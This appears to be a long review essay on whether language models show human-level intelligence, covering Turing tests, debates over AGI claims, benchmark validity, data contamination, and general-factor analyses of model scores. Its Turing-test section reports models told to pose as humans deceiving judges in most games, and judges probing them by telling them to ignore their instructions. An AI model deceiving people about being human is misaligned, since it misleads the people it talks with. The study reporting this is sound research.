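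The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar argument from complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of the problem. A lookup table of replies grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so any machine people can build has to produce its answers in a far more compact way.

Block anticipated this and proposed adding to the definition of intelligence that the machine must produce its replies without an exponential explosion. He and Shieber therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Block adds a condition about what happens inside the machine, and Shieber argues that passing the test is very good evidence that the machine meets it.

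But a judge sees only one of the conversations that could have happened. To explain how one conversation can reveal a general capacity, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which a questioner becomes convinced of something by asking questions that the other side can't predict. Suppose a machine has good replies to only half of the things a judge might say at each turn. It has a one in four chance of getting through two turns. It could still get through twenty by luck, but the chance of that is about one in a million.

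This calculation assumes that judges choose freely from the whole range of possible remarks. If nearly all of them ask about the weather and work, a machine needs to handle only a tiny part of that range.

Even when the argument works, it rules out the table without establishing what the machine uses instead. Shieber says that he has answered only Block, and that some other argument against the test might succeed. A machine could, for example, use simple rules like those in ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. Block describes ELIZA as about 200 lines of code that look for key words in order of rank. If you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father, because "father" outranks "everybody". It also swaps "you" and "I" to turn your remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary still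 asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

ELIZA is tiny and doesn't store conversations, and Block calls it "totally without intelligence". Many compact methods lie between ELIZA and a human mind. Some may rely on general principles and others on a large collection of narrow tricks. A long and varied conversation is evidence that a machine has some compact method for conversation, but not that the method extends to other tasks.

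### The 2025 Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run several Turing tests on language models. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they found that OpenAI's GPT-4, given the best instructions they tried, convinced judges that it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) later ran Turing's three-player version of the test, in which the judge compares a person and a machine directly. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, a judge used a split screen to message a human and an AI at the same time. After at most five minutes, the judge said which one was human and why. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with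 a median length of only eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B with two sets of instructions each. One set told the model to convince the judge that it was human and added some background, such as recent news. The other also gave it the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly replies in fewer than five words. As controls, they included ELIZA and an older model, GPT-4o, without the persona. Their software delayed the AI's messages to imitate the time people take to read, think and type.

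The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

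The study included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying. If they had guessed at random, every system would have scored about 50%, which would have looked like a pass. They usually recognised ELIZA as a machine, so GPT-4.5's high score isn't just a result of careless judging.

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The judges were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with its persona and 64% of the time without it, so by that standard GPT-4.5 did well enough either way. They were right 77% of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s missed Turing's figure by only seven points. (Turing offered it as a forecast, and scholars disagree about whether he meant it as a pass mark.)

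These results make it hard to see the test as a measure of intelligence. Judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in 73% of games, but that doesn't mean the people were less intelligent. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its success rate without changing the underlying model. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write computer programs and explain chemistry and ELIZA can't.

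Most judges weren't looking for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They often gave typos, tone or a gut feeling as reasons for their verdicts. Verdicts were among the most accurate when the judge decided that a witness was human because it didn't know something. The persona instructions described the model as lacking wide knowledge of the world, so it probably benefited from appearing to know less than it did.

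Jones and Bergen agree that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. But they deny that the models won through stylistic tricks alone, since in each game the model had to seem more human than an actual person. They also see little point in dividing the credit between the model and the people who wrote its instructions, because a model's flexibility includes how easily it takes on a new character.

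Tricks such as slang and missing full stops would not have made ELIZA's replies relevant. Eight messages are enough to show that GPT-4.5 could keep up unscripted small talk with strangers, but not that it could do so for an hour or against experts, both of which Jones and Bergen suggest as further tests. The judges who did best said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its instructions, but few judges tried either.

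### The argument from the whole record

A broader argument relies on many kinds of evidence at once. In a comment published in Nature in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes to the question in their title. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

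1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, at a comparable level.
2. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. What current language models say and do meets this standard.

Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the authors' university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. The authors judged that the best models had already reached the first two tiers, and they don't think we should demand the third,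 because we don't demand it of people.

On this view, no single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates". This is an inference to the best explanation. A machine that can only converse may have a trick for conversation. If it also solves olympiad problems and does well in several sciences, a separate trick for each becomes less plausible than one general ability. But the successes may not be independent, since one huge body of training text could have helped with all of them.

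*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of the comment and drew many objections from readers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging people and machines by the same behaviour. He argues that when we credit another person with intelligence, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour, and that this is relevant evidence. In his analogy, a quick look at an apple in a shop is normally enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but not if you know that people have spent a lot of time making convincing fakes and may have put some in the shop.

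Bayes' rule supports him, since false positives may be far more common among machines built to imitate human writing than among people. So there is a reason other than bias to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person. But this leaves open whether some amount of behaviour would be enough.

Maudlin goes further, claiming that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Block's table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that a large and varied set of good answers is strong evidence for it.

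Other critics dispute the definition. Daniel Story points out that the authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require abilities that involve a body. The authors argue that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent and still fail their definition, if controlling a body counts as one of the cognitive tasks people do.

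The philosopher P. D. Magnus doubts that the question has a single answer. In the blog post *Turing cycles*, he describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so in his view AI has reached it in one sense but not in another. GPT-5's uneven scores in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues give this view some support. Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people, but set it aside as too far from most discussion of AI.

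They briefly answer several complaints about the record itself. One complaint is that models state falsehoods with confidence, and the reply is that people have false memories and biases too. Another is that models need far more data than a child does, and the reply is that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, another Daily Nous reader, objects to both replies. She says models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and the gap in data is so large that a child must be learning in a different way.

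The chess example works only if intelligence means current skill, a definition these critics reject. By Chollet's standard of efficient learning, the master who needed one year is the more intelligent, other things being equal.

Will Conner suggests that general intelligence requires agency, meaning the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt while pursuing them. Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't set their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, and compare a model to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. Conner thinks this reply is much too hasty. It is fair if general intelligence means breadth of competence, but not if it includes agency.

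## When does a benchmark score measure the ability it is named after?

Chen and colleagues' case for human-level intelligence relies heavily on test results, so it works only if those tests measure the abilities people take them to measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity. Reasoning is a "construct" because researchers can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what a person or machine does.

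GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 grade-school mathematics problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. OpenAI's GPT-4o gets about 95% of the test questions right. For that score to support the claim that GPT-4o can reason, all of the following have to be true:

- GPT-4o worked out most of its answers, and didn't remember them, guess them or pick them up from clues in the wording.
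- It would do about as well on other grade-school problems.
- Solving such problems takes reasoning, and not only reading and arithmetic.
- This is the kind of reasoning people have in mind when they say that someone can reason, which isn't limited to sums.

Better test design can deal with memorised answers and unrepresentative questions. But to decide whether grade-school problems require reasoning in the ordinary sense, we also need an account of what reasoning is and how a test could measure it.

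### Three accounts of validity

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts from the theory of psychological testing. (An LLM is a large language model.)

Denny Borsboom's causal account is the most demanding. On this account, a test measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. To apply this to GPT-4o, researchers would have to find something inside the model that deserves to be called reasoning and show that it produces the answers. Freiesleben thinks they can't do this yet. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models related to narrow things, such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but nothing comparable for an ability as broad as reasoning.

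Under the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, researchers check whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. A score of 95% on GSM8K might justify using GPT-4o to check a ten-year-old's homework but not to assess a legal argument. Researchers can judge this without settling what exists inside the model. Freiesleben objects that the account gives researchers little help in saying what reasoning is, and if they don't know that, they can't tell which inferences about reasoning a score supports.

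Freiesleben prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. It holds that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things we can observe. He illustrates it with the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues also used to define AGI. In that theory, reasoning covers tasks such as continuing a sequence, working through a syllogism and planning several steps ahead. Reasoning ability should correlate with working memory and be roughly independent of emotional intelligence.

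Researchers who follow this account draw up the network before they write any questions. They then build a test for each narrow task and check whether the questions represent the task fairly and whether two separately written tests of the same task agree. If people will use the score to choose a model for some job, the researchers also check whether it predicts how well the model does that job. Finally, they combine the task scores into a reasoning score and check whether it correlates with scores for other abilities as the network predicts. On this view, GSM8K could be only one part of a test of reasoning.

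Borsboom replies that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a score measures an ability. Freiesleben grants that they don't establish a cause, but points out that they should be present if reasoning does cause the scores, so finding them is at least necessary. Another worry is that the network describes people, and abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in models. Freiesleben would still start from the human network, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will assume the word has its usual meaning.

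The nomological account seems the most useful of the three for deciding which tests to build, but it lets researchers explain away unfavourable results. If a model does very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, they can blame the tests or revise the nomological network. Freiesleben recommends suspecting the tests first, which is sensible while benchmarks are so poor. But if researchers always did one or the other, no result could count against the claim that a model reasons. They would need to say in advance which results would make them abandon that claim.

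### How benchmark designers do in practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out unsuitable ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each, such as how the paper defined the ability, where its test questions came from and how it scored the answers.

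| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even among papers that gave a definition, 47.8% gave one that other researchers would dispute. About 12% of benchmarks took all their questions from whatever sources were easiest to get.

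These percentages are approximate. Two experts coded a sample of 46 papers separately, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper that doesn't defend its test may still have a good one, but it gives readers no reason to think so.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the ability, separate it from other skills, choose representative questions, explain the limits of any recycled material, prepare for leaks, use statistics to compare models, study the mistakes that models make, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. Separating the ability from other skills matters because about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format, so a model that can solve the problem may fail because it gets the format wrong. Questions can be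 unrepresentative when, for example, they come from an exam that bans calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A model that does well on that exam may still struggle with the same kind of problem when the numbers are larger.

When they apply their advice to GSM8K, they conclude that the benchmark is generally a valid test of grade-school mathematics. They also think leaked questions have probably helped raise scores over time, and they ask for more clarity when people move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning".

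### Leaks, cues, wrong answers and guesses

A language model's training text may include test questions and their answers. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues call this "basically inevitable", even if nobody means to cheat, because developers have too much text to clean thoroughly. A benchmark can also become a worse measure when none of its questions are in the training text. If developers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular test, they gradually fit their models to it.

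Besides keeping some questions private, designers can put a unique string of characters in the test files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. They can also write new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on a new set made to resemble GSM8K, so Bean and colleagues suspect leaks.

A multiple-choice question can also give away its own answer. The right option may be longer than the others because it needs more qualifications to be strictly true, and a system could learn to pick the longest option. To check for this, an evaluator can show the model only the options, much as Gardner and colleagues suggest replacing questions with ID numbers. With four options, the model should then score about 25%. If it scores 45%, either the options contain cues or the model has memorised the test.

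Sometimes a benchmark contains errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Astra scored 97.6% on this corrected version, so we can't compare its score directly with scores from before the correction.

Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key usually make scores too low, since a model that solves the problem loses the mark. But they can also help detect leaks. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver should get about 90%. A model that gets 97% has matched most of the wrong answers, so it has probably either seen the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

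Finally, most tests give no marks for a wrong answer and none for a blank, so it always pays to guess. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 on questions with four options. If it knows a share K of the answers and picks at random on the rest, then:

0.70 = K + (1 − K)/4

This gives K = 0.60. The model knew 60 answers, guessed on the other 40 and got 10 of those right.

Now suppose that 20 of the questions had leaked and the model got all 20 right from memory. Its score is still 70%, so it got 50 of the other 80 right, or 62.5%. Putting 0.625 in place of 0.70 gives K = 0.50, which means the model knew the answers to only half of the questions it hadn't seen before (40 of 80) and guessed 10 more correctly.

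Cues in the wording make this worse. If they always let the model rule out two wrong options, half of its guesses will be right. A score of 70% then implies that it knew only 40% of the answers, assuming none had leaked. If a fifth of the test had leaked, the same score implies that it knew only 25% of the remaining answers.

An examiner can stop rewarding blind guesses by taking off a third of a mark for each wrong answer. The model would lose 10 marks for its 30 wrong answers and score 60, which is the right figure if it guessed at random and nothing had leaked. But it would also score 60 if a fifth of the test had leaked, so this penalty doesn't solve the other problems.

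### Changing the question but not the problem

The answers to GSM8K questions are numbers, so guessing hardly helps. Memorisation might help, and one way to look for it is to change the details of a question while keeping the steps needed to solve it. A model that has memorised the original answer will then get the new version wrong.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models. In another version, they added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered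 185.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct (Meta) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

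Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models try to reproduce steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The results with new names and numbers weakly support this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and Llama's went up slightly. Most of the other drops are small, and the original scores come from only 100 questions. A model that can solve 85% of such problems will usually score between about 78% and 92% on a random sample of 100.

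*GSM-Symbolic* also became a case study in a statistics tutorial, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. The dispute is whether to treat the original 100 scores as exact or as a sample with its own uncertainty. Most of the drops are statistically significant if the scores are exact, but Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

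The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which sampling error can't plausibly explain. With these clauses added, the models turned almost any number into a step of the calculation. This resembles the fault Kelly and Dreyfus found in Watson, which they said couldn't judge relevance. But adding a clause changes the task, because the solver now has to decide what to ignore. Some of the clauses are also confusing. In one question, the solver has to work out how much more some loaves of bread cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation is meant to affect the answer.

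According to the LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, people still commonly refer to the GSM-Symbolic paper. But the paper's scores are from 2024, so they are poor evidence about Astra or other current models. Even among that year's models, adding the irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by about half as much as GPT-4o's.

### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam that works for people might not work for models. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways like this, so examiners can choose a few questions that catch all the usual mistakes.

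The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. An interpretation of a concept is a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones, and a keystone is a minimal set of examples such that any human interpretation that gets them all right is the correct one. This guarantee covers only interpretations that people might have. A model that misunderstands haikus in a way no person would could pass the keystone and still misjudge other examples. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

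Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and they failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. For instance, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

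The paper gives a failure rate of 0.55 for judging whether something is an example of the concept. This is the error rate doubled, so that 1 means chance. The models were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with half the time for random guessing.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example (or a non-example) of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, to judge whether it was an example of that concept. On the same doubled scale, the rate at which GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers was 0.64. The rate for o3-mini, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, was 0.03, so this kind of inconsistency isn't inevitable in language models.

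One objection is that defining a concept is too easy a test of understanding it. A student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it, and Turing's oral examiner was meant to detect this. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried stricter tests, in which a model also had to classify some examples correctly, and found that this made only a modest difference.

### Languages that nobody has written in

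*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) uses new tasks to argue for a more favourable view of models and a less favourable view of benchmarks. Zimmerman and colleagues tested the claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, by describing the rules of invented languages to models without giving examples of correct output. They designed the rules so that correct output would look very unlike ordinary text, and ran each task 50 times on each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without written-out reasoning.

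One group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English. When the researchers asked for an ordinary story, GPT-4o typically used none of these pairs. When they listed the pairs in the prompt but still asked for ordinary English, the pairs made up a median of 0.2% of its output. When they said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the figure was 57%. The models were therefore not just copying unusual letters from the prompt. (Llama, which had no extra training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the last two conditions.)

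In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb. When the instructions stressed that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs.

The translation tasks were much harder. One combined about 17 rules and required answers that shared no characters with the prompt, so "two" became "2" and the spaces between words needed a new symbol. Median scores, where 1 is a perfect match with the answer key, were 0.65 for Qwen with written-out reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen occasionally got the whole answer exactly right. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

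Qwen's exact translations are hard to explain as the result of following familiar word patterns, so the study is good evidence that at least some models can represent the meaning of an instruction and act on it. Zimmerman and colleagues avoid calling this reasoning or human-like understanding.

They also argue that the failures cast doubt on benchmarks. OLMo, for instance, scores 85.6% on a benchmark for following instructions, yet its median on the hardest translation task was zero. This argument is weaker, because OLMo's failure shows that a high score doesn't guarantee it can follow instructions this complicated, but the benchmark may still measure how well it follows simpler ones. The hardest task also mixes several difficulties. The answer consists of digits and punctuation, which a model has to produce in many more fragments than English text of the same length, so some models may have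 understood the rules but struggled to write the answer.

### What a fair comparison with people would need

One objection to these experiments is that people also fail on altered questions. Irrelevant information in word problems misleads students, and many people can define a sonnet but not write one. If people's scores fall as much as models' do, the drop can't show that models lack something people have.

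None of these studies measured how people perform on the same tasks. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that changing the names in a problem wouldn't affect a student with real mathematical understanding, but they don't give students' scores. Mancoridis and colleagues list mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often people make other mistakes on those tasks.

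To settle how people compare with models on GSM-Symbolic, researchers would need to find people who do about as well as a given model on the original questions. They would randomly give each person original or altered versions of the same problems, with the model's instructions, enough time and scratch paper, and measure how much accuracy drops on the altered versions. If people average 95% on the originals but 63% when an irrelevant clause is added, the clause lowers their accuracy as much as it lowered GPT-4o's. If they still average 90% with the clause, the original test was a better guide to people's reasoning than to GPT-4o's.

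The researchers would also need several hundred questions. With 100 of each kind, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about ten points.

For the concepts, only people who gave a correct definition would go on to do the same tasks as the models, and graders would not know whose answers they were marking. Volunteers could attempt the invented languages from the same written rules, also without examples.

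Comparing the mistakes would also help, because a person and a model could fail equally often for different reasons. If people also subtract the five small kiwis, the question's wording probably causes the mistake. If people mostly make arithmetic errors while models subtract the kiwis, equal scores would hide the kind of difference that Mancoridis and colleagues warn about.

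## Do abilities rise together, and is scale or design the cause?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the same is true of language models, a high score on one benchmark is some evidence of ability at tasks nobody has tested. The strength of that evidence depends on why the scores rise together.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50. This makes a person's score on one test a useful but imprecise predictor of their score on another. At a correlation of 0.5,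 people who just make the top 2% on one test will, on average, just make about the top 16% on another.

Because people's scores on different tests rise together, statisticians can replace each person's scores with one weighted total and lose surprisingly little information. Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that this total, called the first component, captures as much of the spread in scores between people (the variance) as possible. Factor analysis is similar but also allows for error specific to each test. In people, the general factor, or g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

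Psychologists disagree about what g is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* separates the statistical pattern, which nearly everyone accepts, from the theory that a single capacity in the mind causes it. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, and later researchers have proposed processing speed or a particular brain network.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 skills, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the correlation between real tests. Another theory, mutualism, holds that improving one ability helps improve others, as when reading builds the vocabulary that makes further reading easier.

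### The same pattern in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by analysing models' benchmark scores as they would people's test scores. In an early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models.

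Ilić and Gignac took 591 models from a public leaderboard in March 2024, after removing thousands of near-duplicates, and compared their scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the figure for people, and a single general factor explained 66% of the variance. They had expected four separate abilities under the general factor, as in people, but that structure didn't fit the data.

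The *ADELE technical blog* treats the conflict between three factors and one as a sign that these studies don't meet the conditions for factor analysis, such as a wide enough range of tests. But the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the three factors correlate with one another. The 27 tasks in the earlier data had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single component would have captured at least 57% of the variance there too.

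Newer studies mostly find one large dimension and sometimes a small second one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor across ten popular benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted models' missing scores from their known scores, most accurately with two dimensions. One was general capability, and the other was relative strength at certain kinds of task, which the paper links to how much a model had trained on them.

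| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% of variance in total |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | General factor, 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Two dimensions predict best |

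The percentages aren't strictly comparable. The first component automatically captures a larger share when there are fewer tests, and with five completely unrelated tests it would still capture 20%. Similar tests also inflate that share. Three of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, and none of the 12 measured spatial ability.

These statistics also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests, and adding the test to the battery doesn't change the general factor. A group of models could therefore have a very strong general factor even if they all lacked something essential to general intelligence.

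The strength of the factor doesn't track how capable the models are, either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analysed three periods separately. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models from September 2024 on, when the much stronger reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a fall, and in a single sample that grew one model at a time, the share stayed above 90%. Even if the fall is real, it only means that the newer models differ from one another in more ways.

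The paper also reports that most of the correlations between the five benchmarks turn negative once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24, and presents this as evidence of specialised abilities. But the removal alone would bring the average to about −0.25, because the general factor weighs the five tests about equally and what is left of the scores must therefore sum to roughly zero. The better evidence of specialisation is that competition mathematics still correlates with PhD-level science (0.59), and grade-school sums with short programming problems (0.53).

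### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index uses the pattern to rank models on one scale. Older and newer models have usually taken different tests, and a test that was hard in 2022 may now be too easy to distinguish between current models. The index compares them in much the same way as chess ratings, which can compare two players who have never met because they have opponents in common.

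Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how widely its questions vary in difficulty. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its predicted score is 50%. The published estimates of capability are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula gives GPT-4 17% and GPT-5 93%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The public version of the index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at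 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so the existence of the index is no evidence for a general ability. Ho and colleagues say openly that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. What counts as evidence is how well it works. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. The index also predicted how long a task, in human working time, a model could complete, and it did this better than most single benchmarks. (Both of these have risen steadily over the years, so some agreement between them was likely anyway.)

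The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

An index like this is better at ranking models than at measuring the distance between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the difference in intelligence between 115 and 130 needn't equal that between 85 and 100. A different formula would keep roughly the same order but change the gaps, so a graph of the index can't show on its own that progress is speeding up.

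### How much of the factor is scale?

Bigger models with more training do better at nearly everything, which could produce a general factor without any general ability.

Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8 across a group of models. The first component then captures (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 of the variance, or 87%, which looks like strong evidence for a general factor. Now suppose each test also correlates at 0.9 with scale, the amount of computation, data and parameters that went into training. The correlation that remains between two tests once we remove the effect of scale is called a partial correlation:

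(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = −0.01 / 0.19 ≈ −0.05

So among models of the same scale, a good score on one test would hardly help us predict the score on another. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, not because a single faculty produces both.

Models could still have a general ability in such a case. Scale might create that ability in each model, which then raises all the scores. If scale completely determined the ability, controlling for scale would also control for the ability, and the partial correlation would still be about zero. The calculation shows that a factor across models can reflect differences in scale and need not be an ability inside any one of them.

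In the real data, known measures of scale explain much less than in this example. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Even if it correlated that strongly with every test, controlling for it would lower the tests' average correlation with one another only from 0.73 to about 0.62. A measure of scale would have to correlate at about 0.85 with each test to bring that average to zero. Parameter count is a crude measure because it leaves out the amount of training data. Release date captures more of the field's general progress, and when *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* controlled for it, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

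Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to account for both model size and hidden abilities. Ordinary factor analysis assumes that hidden abilities produce test scores, with some error on each test, but it ignores size, while scaling studies often predict scores from size and ignore hidden abilities. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which produce the scores, plus some error on each test. The error terms matter because a confusingly worded test can lower a language model's score for reasons unrelated to its abilities. The analysis also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, starting at the score expected from guessing, rather than a straight line.

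Kearns applied this structured factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of difficult questions, on subjects from sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion and had reflected the models' size.

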